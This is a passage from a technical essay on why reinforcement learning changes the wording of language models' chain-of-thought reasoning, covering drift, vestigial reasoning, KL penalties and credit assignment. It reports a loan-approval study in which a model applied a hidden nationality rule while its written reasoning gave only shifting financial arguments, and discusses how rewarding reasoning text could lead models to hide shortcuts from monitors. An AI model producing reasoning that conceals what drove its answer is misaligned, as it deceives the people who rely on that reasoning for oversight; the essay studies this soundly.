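The reverse association, between tags on maths problems and needless Python code, barely formed. Yang and colleagues point out that the model's accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% over 30 training steps, while its accuracy on maths stayed between 45% and 50%. We would expect the weak association from the covariance, since a cue can spread by accompanying a skill only if that skill is spreading too.

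The tag's meaning also mattered. Tags that suggested programming, attached to the same factual questions, raised needless searches by at most 3.5 percentage points. The training data linked these tags to search just as consistently, so most of the effect must have depended on associations the model already had, much as a habit's gain depends on $c$.

The experiment concerns tool calls rather than wording, and the searches may have done some harm. When the tag was an instruction about answer format, accuracy on GSM8K was 81.6% with the tag and 93.4% without it. If training had included tagged maths problems, selection might have removed the habit.

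### What the group baseline removes

GRPO compares each rollout only with others for the same prompt, so differences in difficulty between prompts can't create a false association between a word and success. Suppose a model writes "hmm" in 40% of its responses to easy problems, which it solves 90% of the time, and in 10% of its responses to hard ones, which it solves 30% of the time. Suppose also that the word has no effect on success and that there are equally many easy and hard problems. Pooled across prompts, responses with "hmm" still succeed 78% of the time, and those without it 54%.

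With a fixed baseline of 0.6 for every prompt, responses with "hmm" would have an average advantage of +0.18 and the others −0.06. With the group mean as the baseline, both averages are zero. The average push on a useless word is zero with either baseline, so the fixed one would only make the updates noisier. But a researcher who counts words in correct and wrong responses without separating the prompts will find a gap of 24 points and could easily mistake it for selection.

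Subtracting the group mean doesn't remove differences between rollouts for the same prompt, such as their approach, an early slip or their length. *CWM* (2025), Meta's report on an open-weights coding model, notes that longer rollouts are more likely to fail, and weights the group mean by length so that the average token doesn't get a negative advantage. Long rollouts still get lower advantages than short ones, so habits common in long rollouts are still associated with failure.

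### Repeated words as spandrels

1a3orn suggests that this kind of accident explains the repeated words in the reasoning of OpenAI's o3, where "illusions" or "disclaim" can appear ten times or more in a short passage. He compares the model to an athlete who wins some important games in red socks and then always wears them. During a long, difficult stretch of training, the successful rollouts might happen to repeat a word after some good reasoning. The update makes both the reasoning and the repetition more likely, so they recur together. A commenter, ACCount, added that language models are already prone to repetition, so the first instances need no special explanation.

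1a3orn expects that, if the account is correct, removing the repeated words would reduce performance slightly or not at all, and that analyzing the network might show that they are unusually disconnected from the other tokens.

Training updates that make a useless repetition more or less likely cancel on average, so the account as stated depends on luck, and the first stage of the process is drift. Updates that consistently favor the repetition require shared parameters, and the name *spandrel* suits that case well. In architecture, spandrels are the spaces left over between arches, such as those of a church. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin borrowed the word in 1979 for traits that are by-products of other traits.

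Luck matters most on hard problems. Suppose one rollout in a group of 16 succeeds, which gives it an advantage of 3.87, and the model repeats the word 5% of the time. The log-odds of the repetition rise by about $0.23s$ on average if the successful rollout contains it, which happens one time in twenty, and fall by an average of $0.012s$ otherwise. With $s = 0.1$, even the increase takes the probability only from 5% to about 5.1%, so making the repetition common would take many lucky groups, or a parameter that affects many contexts at once.

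*CWM* reports a similar effect with gibberish, which usually lowers reward and becomes rarer early in training. It can increase later, especially on long software-engineering tasks, when some successful rollouts that contain it get reinforced. The developers stopped the increase by discarding every rollout that contained a rare token to which the model had given a probability below about one in a million. Their training also used a higher upper clipping limit and no KL penalty, both of which make it easier for rare tokens to become more probable. *CWM* gives no figures for the increase and doesn't establish whether the gibberish had begun to help or had only accompanied success.

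### Vestigial reasoning and the loan task

Unlike a hitchhiking habit, which never helped, some useless text may have been useful earlier in training. Caleb Biddulph's *Vestigial reasoning in RL* (2025) compares some reasoning to vestigial organs, because a pattern can be associated with high reward early in training and remain after the model no longer needs it.

Biddulph's main example comes from *Do Models Say What They Learn?* by Andy Arditi and colleagues (2025). They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model, descriptions of loan applicants, including age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses. The model had to write its reasoning and then recommend approval or rejection. In the main experiment, the correct answer was to approve every Canadian and reject every American. After about 150 steps of GRPO, the model followed this rule in 99.5% of 2,000 new cases.

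Its reasoning never gave nationality as a factor. Nationality appeared in 43.9% of responses (42.8% before training), usually in a summary of the application. The reasoning consisted of ordinary financial arguments that changed to suit the outcome. For a 65-year-old administrator whose expenses exceeded income by $1,090, the deficit was "not significant enough to be a major concern" if the applicant was Canadian, but for an otherwise identical American it made the risk of default relatively high.

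Biddulph predicted that the trained model could do without this reasoning, and Arditi tested this by forcing the response to begin with the recommendation.

| Condition | Recommendations that followed the rule |
|---|---|
| Reasoning first, as in training | 99.5% |
| Immediate recommendation, original prompt | 73.6% |
| Immediate recommendation, prompt that asks only for a recommendation | 81.3% |

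Biddulph concludes that the reasoning is vestigial and that the model can do without it most of the time. He attributes the lost accuracy to the unfamiliar format. However, if half of the applicants were Canadian, guessing would give 50% accuracy, and the model would have kept only about half of its advantage over guessing with the original prompt and a little under two thirds with the modified one.

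Another test suggests that the model did use its reasoning when it was there. Arditi and colleagues took 1,200 responses whose reasoning didn't mention nationality, changed the nationality in the prompt and kept the reasoning fixed. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, although the rule now required the opposite. That share fell to 75% when the model could add to the fixed reasoning before answering, and to about 37% when the researchers deleted the second half of the reasoning and let the model rewrite it.

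These results are compatible if the model learned to reach the answer both directly from the nationality and through its own financial argument. The argument was largely dispensable but not neutral in the sense defined earlier, because swapping "a minor deficit" for "a serious deficit" could change the recommendation. One commenter expected the model to stop relying on the argument with longer training, since the keyword in the prompt is more reliable. Arditi agreed that nothing in the existing training pushed the model to stop using the argument.

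In the same study, Arditi and colleagues used other rules to test whether training reinforces text that correlates with reward. For each rule, they measured how strongly explicit use of the relevant attribute correlated with a correct answer before training. Training tended to make the model use the attribute in its reasoning more often if the correlation was positive and less often if it was negative. For example, a model that mentions net income will normally favour applicants with a surplus, which helps if the rule is to approve people with positive net income and hurts if the rule is to approve those with negative net income.

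This is good evidence for selection, but not for hitchhiking, because mentioning net income affected the recommendation. It also fits the idea of vestigial reasoning, in which mentioning the attribute stops affecting the reward once the model applies the rule directly, and the text stays as selection left it. Biddulph expects the mix of explicit and implicit reasoning to stay fixed from then on. A simpler explanation is that the reward produces few updates late in training. At 99.5% accuracy, 96% of groups of eight would be entirely correct, so every response in them would have zero advantage. However, the changes in how often the model used an attribute were modest, and another language model judged whether it had done so, which was difficult for some rules.

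### Dispensable reasoning on other tasks

The loan rule is so simple that no reasoning is necessary. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini et al., 2026) examined a more varied set of 40 tasks, mainly with Qwen2.5-3B. The researchers cut each chain of thought at every token and measured how much the probability of the final answer differed from its probability after the full text. By this measure, the importance of the reasoning fell during training on 19 tasks and ended close to zero on 18.

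Training the model to answer directly worked about as well or better on tasks where the reasoning ended up unimportant and too vague for another model to recover the answer. On matrix manipulation, for instance, accuracy could improve while the reasoning shrank to a general plan.

Only part of this is vestigial reasoning, meaning reasoning that was once useful. Tasks that began with unimportant reasoning rarely improved, so the text may never have helped on those tasks. Where training raised accuracy by more than 50 points, the reasoning reliably became more important. Yu and colleagues therefore show that outcome rewards leave plenty of dispensable text in place on easier tasks, but they don't show that this text spread because it accompanied success.

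*Correlation or Causation* (2025), by contrast, reports that its measure of reliance on spurious features fell from 39% to around 17% over 2,000 steps in models that had learned from example reasoning before reinforcement learning. If this result is general, outcome rewards do remove some accidental associations. A misleading feature can lower the reward by changing the answer, so training can discourage reliance on it, but this does not apply to a word that has no effect on the answer.

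### Whether optimisation would clear it away

Biddulph originally expected reinforcement learning to make every reasoning token useful, but changed that view because an outcome-only reward does not penalize useless text. Biddulph argues that if training taught a model to write only what it needed, the loan model should eventually have learned to write no reasoning at all.

A commenter replied that developers often penalise length, and guessed that most useless tokens would disappear under such a penalty if rewards depended only on outcomes and the inputs were familiar. Biddulph agreed that a length penalty would probably fix the problem, but advised against it because it could encourage the model to pack hidden meaning into fewer words. In the loan task, it would also remove text that might still reveal something about what the model used to consider.

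A length penalty lowers the reward when a response contains superfluous text, so it discourages long vestigial arguments and repeated words. But it doesn't favor one useless habit over another of the same length.

Another commenter asked whether vestigial reasoning would appear on problems too hard to solve without written working. Biddulph thought it would, because a model might be able to do five steps of a 20-step proof at once and still write out all 20. Removing the whole chain of thought on such problems would make the model fail, even if most of the lines were unnecessary.

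### From a chance association to a useful one

Drift and selection can also act on the same habit in turn. Suppose the model initially writes "hmm" 50% of the time at some point in its reasoning, and a run of lucky batches raises this to 73%. The model now gets more training on the text that follows "hmm", as with the more common "so" earlier, and may become slightly better at continuing from it. If it does, the choice is no longer neutral, and selection can keep "hmm" common.

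Jozdien, a commenter on 1a3orn's post, proposes a similar outcome for strange words in general. They might carry none of the reasoning but become "vestigially useful", perhaps because each one gives the network another pass to compute. If so, removing them should reduce performance a little. But Jozdien notes that removing words a model normally writes also puts it in an unfamiliar situation, which could reduce performance by itself.

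1a3orn's post ends with a longer version of this sequence, in which a spandrel survives because it happens to break up stale reasoning and later becomes part of how the model reasons. In the discussion under *The Unintelligibility is Ours*, Biddulph attributed o3's style to language drift, adding that an efficient code would not need to repeat a word several times in a row. If drift did introduce the repeated words, selection could still keep them there, and two runs from the same starting model could come to depend on different words.

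## What holds drift back

Several things can limit drift. Some pull a word back towards its original probability, while others only make the random steps smaller.

### The KL penalty

The KL penalty is the one standard term in the training objective that directly opposes drift. The training program multiplies the policy's divergence from the reference model, usually the model from before reinforcement learning, by a coefficient $\beta$ and subtracts the result from the objective. For a choice between two words, this changes the log-odds $z$ on average by

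$$-\,s\,\beta\,p(1-p)\,(z-z_0)$$

per update, where $z_0$ is the reference model's log-odds. Like a spring, the penalty pulls harder the further the log-odds have moved, at least while the displacement is small.

Near $z_0$, each update's pull reduces the variance of $z$ by about $2s\beta\,p(1-p)\,\mathrm{Var}(z)$, and the noise adds $s^2p(1-p)/G$. The two balance when

$$\mathrm{Var}(z) = \frac{s}{2\beta G}$$

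and it takes roughly $1/(s\beta\,p(1-p))$ updates to get there. For $s = 0.1$, groups of 16 and an even choice, the typical displacement in log-odds is:

| $\beta$ | After 1,410 updates | Once settled | Updates needed to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | no limit | – |
| 0.001 | 0.46 | 1.8 | 40,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 4,000 |
| 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 1,000 |

DeepSeekMath uses a KL penalty coefficient of 0.04. Over 1,410 updates, the length of the runs by Rad and colleagues, that coefficient would typically keep the probability of "thus" between 43% and 57%. A coefficient of 0.001 would make almost no difference to the drift.

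The settled value for 0.001 is also too optimistic, because the formula assumes small displacements. The pull contains the factor $p(1-p)$, so it weakens as one word's probability approaches 1. Without the assumption of small displacements, the same random walk would give one of the two words more than 90% of the probability about 62% of the time.

The strength of the pull also depends on how the training program computes the penalty. According to *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), developers use the penalty partly to prevent language drift, but open-source training programs implement it inconsistently. When a program differentiates the DeepSeekMath estimator as part of the loss, the average pull is $s\beta(p-p_0)$, where $p_0$ is the reference probability. This matches the formula above for small displacements, but it is 11 times as strong as that formula for a choice that has moved from 50%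 to 99%. With this estimator and a coefficient of 0.001, one word would have more than 90% of the probability only about 20% of the time.

#### What the penalty preserves

The collapse theorem of Dang and colleagues assumes no KL penalty. They also prove that if REINFORCE with a KL penalty converges, the equally good arms end with the same relative probabilities they started with. For example, if one good arm starts at 30% and another at 10%, the first is still three times as likely as the second at the end, however rare the bad arm has become.

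The proof looks for a policy at which the average update is zero. There, an arm's reward minus $\beta$ times the logarithm of its probability relative to the reference must be the same for every arm. Arms with equal rewards must therefore have grown by the same factor. (The published proof adds the penalty where it should subtract it, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the sign.)

The theorem assumes that training converges, which is a strong condition. With a fixed step size, REINFORCE never settles on a mixture of good arms, because each update still changes the sampled arm's probability. The theorem therefore gives the centre around which the probabilities fluctuate, and the variance formula above gives the size of the fluctuations.

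*Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for whole responses grouped by reward. The divergence from the reference model splits into two parts, one for the probability of each group and one for the distribution of responses within each group. Changing the distribution within a group increases the divergence without increasing the reward, so the best policy keeps the reference model's distribution within each group.

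The penalty also counteracts the systematic preference for common responses. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that without the penalty, the policy collapses to the valid strategies that were most probable at the start, so it analyses the limit as the penalty approaches zero. In the noise-free analysis by Rad and colleagues, any positive penalty coefficient prevents total collapse to right or wrong answers, although the equilibrium may be very close to total collapse.

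With noise and a finite run, a tiny coefficient $\beta$ isn't enough to hold drift back. At the settings above, $\beta$ has to be at least 0.003 to keep the settled displacement below 1, and about 0.03 for the displacement to settle within 1,410 updates.

*ARMOR* (2026) points out that the usual form of the penalty discourages a model from writing what the reference model would rarely write, but does little to stop it from abandoning valid options. In its experiments, which continued to train an already optimised model, the policy dropped reasoning paths that generalised, and performance fell. Dropping an ordinary option does increase the penalty, but by much less than adopting a very rare one. If an even choice between two words goes entirely to one, the divergence at that point is 0.69. If a word with a reference probability of one in a million rises to 50%, the divergence is 6.2, nine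 times as much.

#### Which recipes still use it

Many recent training recipes have no KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025) leaves it out of the objective. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model, calls removing it common practice and found that doing so caused neither over-optimisation nor instability. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for science and mathematics, removed it because the policy and the reference model didn't both fit in the memory of two GPUs. *Learning When to Think* (2026) argues that the penalty limits exploration, in particular of behaviours that the starting model rarely produces. If so, removing it makes room for useful new behaviours, but also for useless changes in wording.

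*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO collapsed without a penalty when the reward was rare and came only at the end. However, the paper's penalty of 0.04 measured divergence from the policy that had generated the current rollouts. Because that reference moves along with the model, the penalty can limit the change made with one batch of rollouts, but it doesn't pull the wording back to where it was a thousand updates ago.

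*Scaling Up RL* (2025) compromises by keeping the KL penalty but periodically replacing the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. It reports that the penalty slowed the decline in entropy more effectively than the changes from DAPO or an adjusted sampling temperature. As training continued, though, the penalty could come to dominate the training loss and shrink the updates, which is why the reference model was replaced.

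Each replacement makes the accumulated drift part of the new reference. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.04 and the program replaces the reference every 1,000 updates. At the settings above, the typical displacement from the original wording reaches 1 after about 15,000 updates, compared with 6,400 without a penalty. With a permanent reference, the typical displacement would never exceed about 0.28.

### The model's need to understand its own text

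If a change in wording causes errors in the model's later steps, it lowers the success rate, so training selects against it even without a KL penalty.

In the pen problem, suppose the model sometimes writes "Each box holds several pens" instead of "Each box holds 12 pens," and later has to go back to the question for the number. If the vaguer sentence lowers a success rate of about 50% by one percentage point, the advantage gap is 0.02. With groups of 16, the effect of selection exceeds the noise after about 625 updates, when the typical random displacement is only 0.3 at a step size of 0.1.

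Under what biologists call *functional constraint*, parts of a gene where most changes would damage a protein evolve slowly. Pseudogenes, which no longer produce a working protein, accumulate changes quickly. In a chain of thought, intermediate results and variable names should likewise be far more stable than connectives.

The constraint also makes it hard to replace one established meaning with another. In the signalling game of Jacob and colleagues, if the executor follows the English meaning of messages 95% of the time, an instructor who reverses them wins only 5% of the time. A word whose meaning matters for the answer can't simply change meaning while the rest of the model still uses the old one.

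The constraint keeps the text useful to the model but doesn't keep it readable for people. "12," "twelve," "a dozen" and the Chinese word for twelve may all work equally well in the next line of arithmetic. Dropping articles or abbreviating "therefore" may also make no difference. A model trained on many languages, program code and people's private notes can use far more kinds of text than most readers can follow, and the reward doesn't depend on whether a person can read it.

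A gradual change can also keep the reasoning useful at every step, because the model gets more practice at continuing from a new usage as that usage spreads. Similarly, speakers of a language understand their parents and children, but after enough generations nobody can easily read the old texts.

The constraint is weak if the reasoning has little effect on the answer, as on many of the tasks that Yu and colleagues examined. On such tasks, even a change that made the text incomprehensible to the model might reduce reward only slightly. Functional constraint should therefore matter most on problems that the model can't solve without written working.

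### Shared parameters and pretraining

Functional constraint can also apply to wording that is neutral in one context, if the same parameters affect another context where the wording matters. "So" and "thus" might be interchangeable in 99% of their uses, but in the other 1% "thus" makes the model stop too early and lowers the success rate by one percentage point. If one parameter controls the preference in every context, favoring "thus" lowers the average success rate by 0.01 percentage points. In the earlier example with batches of 512 rollouts and ten uses per rollout, this is about the largest difference that still lets drift move the log-odds between the two words by a full unit.

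Training on a wider range of tasks should strengthen this constraint, because changing a word could then do harm in more contexts. Jacob and colleagues proved that multitask training eliminates semantic drift in a family of signalling games, and they also found less drift in a more complex strategy game. The messages in these games passed between separate agents and usually affected the reward, so the results support the argument about useful words more directly than the one about interchangeable connectives.

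Pretraining limits drift by determining how much choice there is at the start. Park and colleagues found that at most positions, one token already has nearly all the probability. If that token has 99%, a random step from its own updates is a fifth as large as it would be if two tokens were equally likely. Over 6,400 updates at the settings above, its probability would typically move from 99% to between 98.8% and 99.2%.

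Pretraining gives the model its initial wording but doesn't correct later drift, because nothing in the reinforcement learning objective keeps the model close to its pretrained version unless developers mix in ordinary text or add a KL penalty.

Shared parameters can also spread changes, as when selection for the right equation made "hmm" more common. They therefore limit changes that are harmful in some contexts, but may increase those that do no harm in any context.

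### Smaller and fewer random steps

Larger groups, smaller steps and fewer informative prompts all reduce the noise that causes drift, but they don't push a word's probability back toward its original value. How much they slow drift depends on how the rest of the training compensates.

If developers cut the step size by a factor of ten and train for ten times as many updates, a consistent push has the same total effect, but the random displacement falls by a factor of about three. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* cites the small learning rates of prominent training pipelines to justify a model with no noise. That model is a reasonable approximation when selection is strong, but it leaves out neutral drift, because only noise moves a neutral choice.

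A decaying learning rate has a more modest effect, because it shrinks the later updates but does not undo the drift from earlier ones. If the step size falls linearly to zero, the final random displacement is 58% of what a constant step size would produce over the same number of updates, and the total effect of a consistent push is halved.

*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* tested different learning rates for ordinary GRPO. Doubling the constant rate raised the accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B by 1.9 percentage points but lowered that of Qwen2.5-1.5B by about three. Starting at the doubled rate and decaying to zero avoided the drop. By the calculation above, a doubled constant rate doubles the random displacement, while the decaying schedule increases it by only 15%. The result is consistent with noise causing the drop, but too high a rate can also damage a model in other ways.

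Larger groups and batches reduce the noise under plain gradient descent, but Adam largely cancels this reduction for parameters whose gradient is all noise, as the earlier estimates showed. With a KL penalty, larger batches do help under Adam, because a smaller random gradient makes the penalty's consistent pull a larger part of the update. In the simple two-word model with this penalty, quadrupling the batch size halves the settled variance under Adam and reduces it to a quarter under plain gradient descent.

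#### Prompts that give no update

Solved problems produce fewer random updates, but many recipes now discard groups with identical rewards and sample others instead. *DAPO* requires every group to contain both correct and wrong answers, and *Olmo 3* also refills the batch to keep its size constant. Wording used only in solved problems still stops drifting, but parameters shared across problems keep getting full-sized random updates.

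Discarding solved prompts can also remove a stabilising influence. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) collected 190 mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had either solved in all 512 attempts or failed in all 512. When training used only these problems, the advantages vanished and the KL penalty dominated the updates.

If a recipe has a penalty and keeps prompts where every sampled answer succeeds, the penalty pulls the wording back on those prompts without adding noise. At a success rate of 99%, for example, only 8% of groups of eight contain both successes and failures. Only those groups add noise, but the penalty acts on every group, so the settled variance is about a thirteenth of what the formula gives. Filtering out the other 92% would remove this effect.

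#### Rounding

Low-precision weights might also block small changes. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, adjacent values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. At a learning rate of 0.000001, Adam typically changes a weight by about 0.000001 per update. A program that stored a weight near 0.02 only in bfloat16 would round each such change away, so neither drift nor useful learning could change the weight.

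Training programs often keep a 32-bit copy of the weights, in which small changes accumulate, and round it to get the weights used for sampling. A weight that starts at a value the rounded format can represent has to move by about 0.00006 before its rounded version changes. Updates of 0.000001 take about 60 steps to do this if they all go in the same direction, and about 3,700 if their directions are random. In a short run, rounding could therefore hide much of the drift in such a weight without hiding the effect of selection.

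Across a whole network, this protection is probably weak. Many weights have 32-bit values so close to a rounding boundary that a tiny change can carry them across it. Averaged over many weights, the rounded changes roughly match the true ones. Small updates evidently do take effect. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, which used a learning rate of 0.000001, accuracy under ordinary GRPO rose from about 25% after 50 updates to about 41% after 584. But that improvement came from consistent pushes, so it isn't evidence of how much random movement survives rounding.

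### Giving neutral words less credit

A method that gave credit only to tokens that affect the answer would remove the random pushes on neutral words at the source.

*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* comes close to this idea by trying to reduce aliased credit, the part of a token's update that belongs to other tokens. One version of the method replaces each reasoning token in turn with a padding token and measures how much the model's distribution over final answers changes. Another version takes less compute because it estimates all these effects with a single backward pass. The method then shrinks the advantage of tokens with little effect, increases it for tokens with a large effect, and rescales the weights to keep their total the same.

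If the method reduces a neutral token's weight to a tenth, its random steps are a tenth as large, and reaching a given displacement takes 100 times as many updates. In the earlier example, that is 640,000 updates instead of 6,400.

On Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks rose from 51.3% with GRPO to 53.7% with the padding version and 53.2% with the faster one. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it rose from 57.3% to 59.5% and 59.2%. Training took 4.2 times as long per token with the padding version and 1.4 times as long with the faster one.

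These gains came from combining weaker updates for unimportant tokens with stronger updates for important ones. Random token weights barely changed the average, which was 51.1%. Using only the stronger updates made training unstable. Using only the weaker updates reduced accuracy from 90.5% to 85.2% on GSM8K and from 75.8% to 70.1% on MATH500. That setting would probably protect filler best, but developers who care only about accuracy have little reason to use it.

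The method also measures whether a token is important, not whether the choice of that token is neutral. Replacing "12" with a padding token could ruin the answer even though "twelve" would have worked just as well. The method would then strengthen the updates to this word, up to threefold before the rescaling, and its spelling would drift up to nine times as fast. The method reliably protects only filler, which the model could do without, from drift.

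A better test for neutrality would substitute an alternative the model might have written. The paper does this to check its importance scores by replacing a token with the second most likely one, letting the model finish the response, and recording whether the answer is still correct. Both versions of the method were more reliable than an entropy-based score at finding the tokens that changed the outcome. But a single continuation can't detect a small difference in success rate, and the paper doesn't measure whether wording changed less during training.

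#### Less weight on all reasoning

A simpler approach lowers the weight of all reasoning tokens alike. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Resolving Action Bottleneck*, and also favoured uncertain tokens within the actions. They trained agents that think and then act over several turns, for example to push boxes around a grid or shop on a simulated website. Reasoning made up 85% to 97% of the agents' tokens. Under PPO, the method raised the final success rate in every setting tested, in one case from 16.2% to 81.4%.

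Giving reasoning tokens a lower weight in the loss slows their drift less than the weights suggest, because the program divides the loss by the sum of the weights. In the box-pushing task, 96% of the tokens are reasoning. If they get a weight of 0.1 and the actions a weight of 1, updates to the reasoning are still about 74% as large as with equal weights, and drift is a little more than half as fast. Adam could change these figures, since it also rescales the updates.

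Training on the shopping task eventually collapsed when all credit was removed from the reasoning. He et al. attribute this to the model still needing to refine its reasoning there. Freezing wording this way is also risky because updates to the actions still change shared parameters, and without credit for the reasoning, nothing directly corrects any damage they do to it.

#### Scoring individual steps

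*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* tested rewards for parts of a solution. The method cut each response at five points, sampled up to four continuations from each cut, and credited each segment with the change in the estimated chance of success. The standard version added this credit to the rollout's usual advantage, so neutral tokens still received all the noise from that advantage, plus some from the new term.

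Another version credits each segment only with the change in the estimated chance of success. This could reduce the noise on neutral words, but the estimates are themselves random. If a segment leaves the chance of success unchanged at 50%, four continuations at each end give its credit a variance of 0.125, half that of the final reward. With one continuation at each end, the variance is 0.5, twice that of the final reward, so neutral words would drift faster than under ordinary outcome rewards unless the program rescaled the credit.

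This reward also takes a lot of compute. With four continuations per cut, 91% of all generated tokens went into continuations that the model never trained on. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the reward scored 1.5 percentage points above ordinary GRPO after the same number of updates, but 14.3 points below it for the same number of generated tokens and 7.8 points below it for the same training time. In a further study, none of the four variants beat ordinary GRPO with the same training time.

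Giving the step scores too much weight also moved the model further from its initial policy. In one experiment, the divergence was about 30 times that of runs with a low weight, and accuracy fell from 25% to 12%, while response length hardly changed. Finer-grained credit assignment can therefore remove one source of random movement and still change the model more than the method it replaces.

### Acting on the text directly

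Developers can also reward the text itself. When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a language-consistency reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language. The reward reduced performance slightly, but DeepSeek kept it because people preferred the result.

A language-consistency reward discourages single foreign words much more weakly than whole passages. In a chain of 1,000 words, one Chinese word lowers the consistency score by only 0.001. At a success rate of 50% and with groups of 16, selection against that word alone would need more than 60,000 updates to outweigh the noise. An early switch that makes half of the response Chinese lowers the score by 0.5, so selection acts against it almost at once.

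The reward also has a much stronger effect on solved problems, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. Suppose all eight rollouts are correct, four entirely in English and four with 1% Chinese words. The English rollouts have an advantage of +1 and the others −1, although their scores differ by only 0.01. If half of the rollouts were wrong, the same difference would change the advantage by only about 0.02.

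As a side effect, solved problems start to produce noise again. The advantages in the group of samples for such a problem also apply to words like "so" and "thus", so rewarding one feature of the text can keep other wording drifting. A language count wouldn't detect that drift or discourage a strange English phrase, such as a repeated "disclaim."

In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, a strict verifier that accepted only boxed answers kept models boxing their answers without lowering accuracy. The default verifier accepted the last number in the response if there was no box, and models trained with it gradually stopped boxing their answers. This change was probably not pure drift, since a random walk would be unlikely to go the same way in different runs. But it does show that a convention can disappear when the reward doesn't require it.

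*Aryabhata 2* enforces its format by multiplying the accuracy reward by a format reward. A well-formatted wrong answer therefore gets zero reward, and the format affects the update only in groups with at least one correct answer.

#### Length penalties

According to *SmartThinker* (2026), most GRPO methods for efficient reasoning use a fixed reward that combines accuracy and length. *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes DAPO's narrower version as a penalty for responses that reach the length limit, so it has little influence on the wording of ordinary responses.

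A general length penalty replaces random changes with a push towards shorthand. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 per 1,000 tokens, and leaving out articles saves 50 tokens. At a success rate of 50%, the advantage gap between the two styles is about 0.01, and selection for dropping articles outweighs the noise after 2,500 updates with groups of 16. The push is much stronger in groups where every answer is correct. The penalty makes the text less repetitive but may also make it harder to read.

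#### Fine-tuning and averaging

Supervised fine-tuning between stages of reinforcement learning can reset wording that has drifted, but how much depends on who wrote the examples. DeepSeek sampled correct responses from a model partway through R1's training, removed those with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code, and used the rest to fine-tune the base model again. Returning to the base model discarded the changed weights, but the new model learned from the old one's text. If "thus" had drifted from 50% to 73%, it would appear in about 73% of the relevant examples, and the new model would learn that frequency. The fine-tuning would reset only the features that the filter removed.

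Averaging the weights of an early and a late version of a model might also limit drift. Dang and colleagues did this for supervised fine-tuning, where continued training had made responses less varied. An equal average restored most of the lost success over repeated attempts and also improved accuracy on single attempts. When the weights have changed only slightly, an equal average would halve both the drift since the early version and the useful changes. Their results suggest that the benefits of training can survive averaging surprisingly well, though they didn't test it as a remedy for drift.

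#### Whether this makes reasoning less candid

The main objection to rewarding the reasoning text is that a model may learn to write reasoning that looks acceptable but doesn't show how it reached its answer. If a grader penalises any mention of a shortcut, for example, the model can earn a higher reward by taking the shortcut without mentioning it. People who read the chain of thought to check for misbehaviour would then lose useful evidence.

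The risk arguably depends on what the reward measures. A reward that counts English words gives the same score to an English sentence that admits a shortcut and to one that conceals it. A model that grades readability could easily score a tidy justification above an honest account full of doubts and false starts. Length penalties fall somewhere in between, because admissions and cover stories both add length.

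A KL penalty avoids judging the text by a separate standard, but it still discourages anything the reference model would rarely write, which could include an unusual but truthful remark.

Reasoning text can omit factors behind a decision even when training doesn't directly reward how the text looks. The loan model was trained without such a reward, and its reasoning still never listed nationality as a factor.

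## What trained models show

If neutral drift explains strange reasoning, wording should change slowly, regardless of success, and in different directions in different training runs. Several studies of trained models provide evidence about these predictions, although most were designed to answer other questions.

### How much of the text changes

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, compares models token by token before and after reinforcement learning. Trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B each generated 32 responses to every problem from the 2024 AIME. At every position in these responses, the team measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the trained model's next-token probabilities and the base model's. This symmetric variant of the KL divergence is 0 for identical distributions and at most 0.69.

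The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for a version trained with DAPO, and at more than 98% for SimpleRL, a version trained with GRPO under tighter constraints. Supervised fine-tuning changed a much larger share of positions.

This is weaker evidence against drift than it seems. At most of the unchanged positions, the model was already nearly certain of the next token, so there was little room for change of any kind. The measure is also insensitive to moderate drift. If two words start out equally likely and the probability of one rises to 64%, the divergence is only 0.01. It is 0.03 at 73% and 0.10 at 90%. With the earlier step size of 0.1, groups of 16 and no KL penalty, random steps over 1,410 updates would typically move one word from 50% to about 62%, a divergence of 0.007, which the team treats as low.

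Drift is a poor explanation for the positions that changed a lot. The team counts a divergence above 0.1 as high, and a choice between two equally likely tokens must shift by about 2.2 units of log-odds to reach that threshold. This is nearly five times the typical random displacement over 1,410 updates. Unless the random steps were much larger than assumed, most of these changes must have come from selection or another systematic effect.

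The team also tested whether the changed tokens affect accuracy. One model wrote the response, but wherever the two models' predictions differed by more than a threshold, the program drew the next token from the other model. These are the results on AIME 2024, counting only draws that actually changed the token:

| Main writer | Source of replacements | Tokens replaced per response | Accuracy without replacements | Accuracy with replacements |
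|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base model | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Base model | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base model | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Together, these choices account for nearly all of the improvement, as expected under selection. On average, each base-model token inserted into a response lowered accuracy by about 0.6 percentage points for SimpleRL and 0.2 for DAPO. The earlier limits for noticeable drift were about 0.3 points for a choice with its own parameter and 0.01 points for a preference shared across many contexts. The average effect was therefore close to the first limit but far too large to count as neutral under the second. These averages don't show whether every replacement mattered a little or a few mattered a great deal.

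Many of the replaced tokens looked interchangeable to a human reader. The team concludes that even such substitutions can change the course of the reasoning. If so, researchers can't identify neutral choices just by reading the text.

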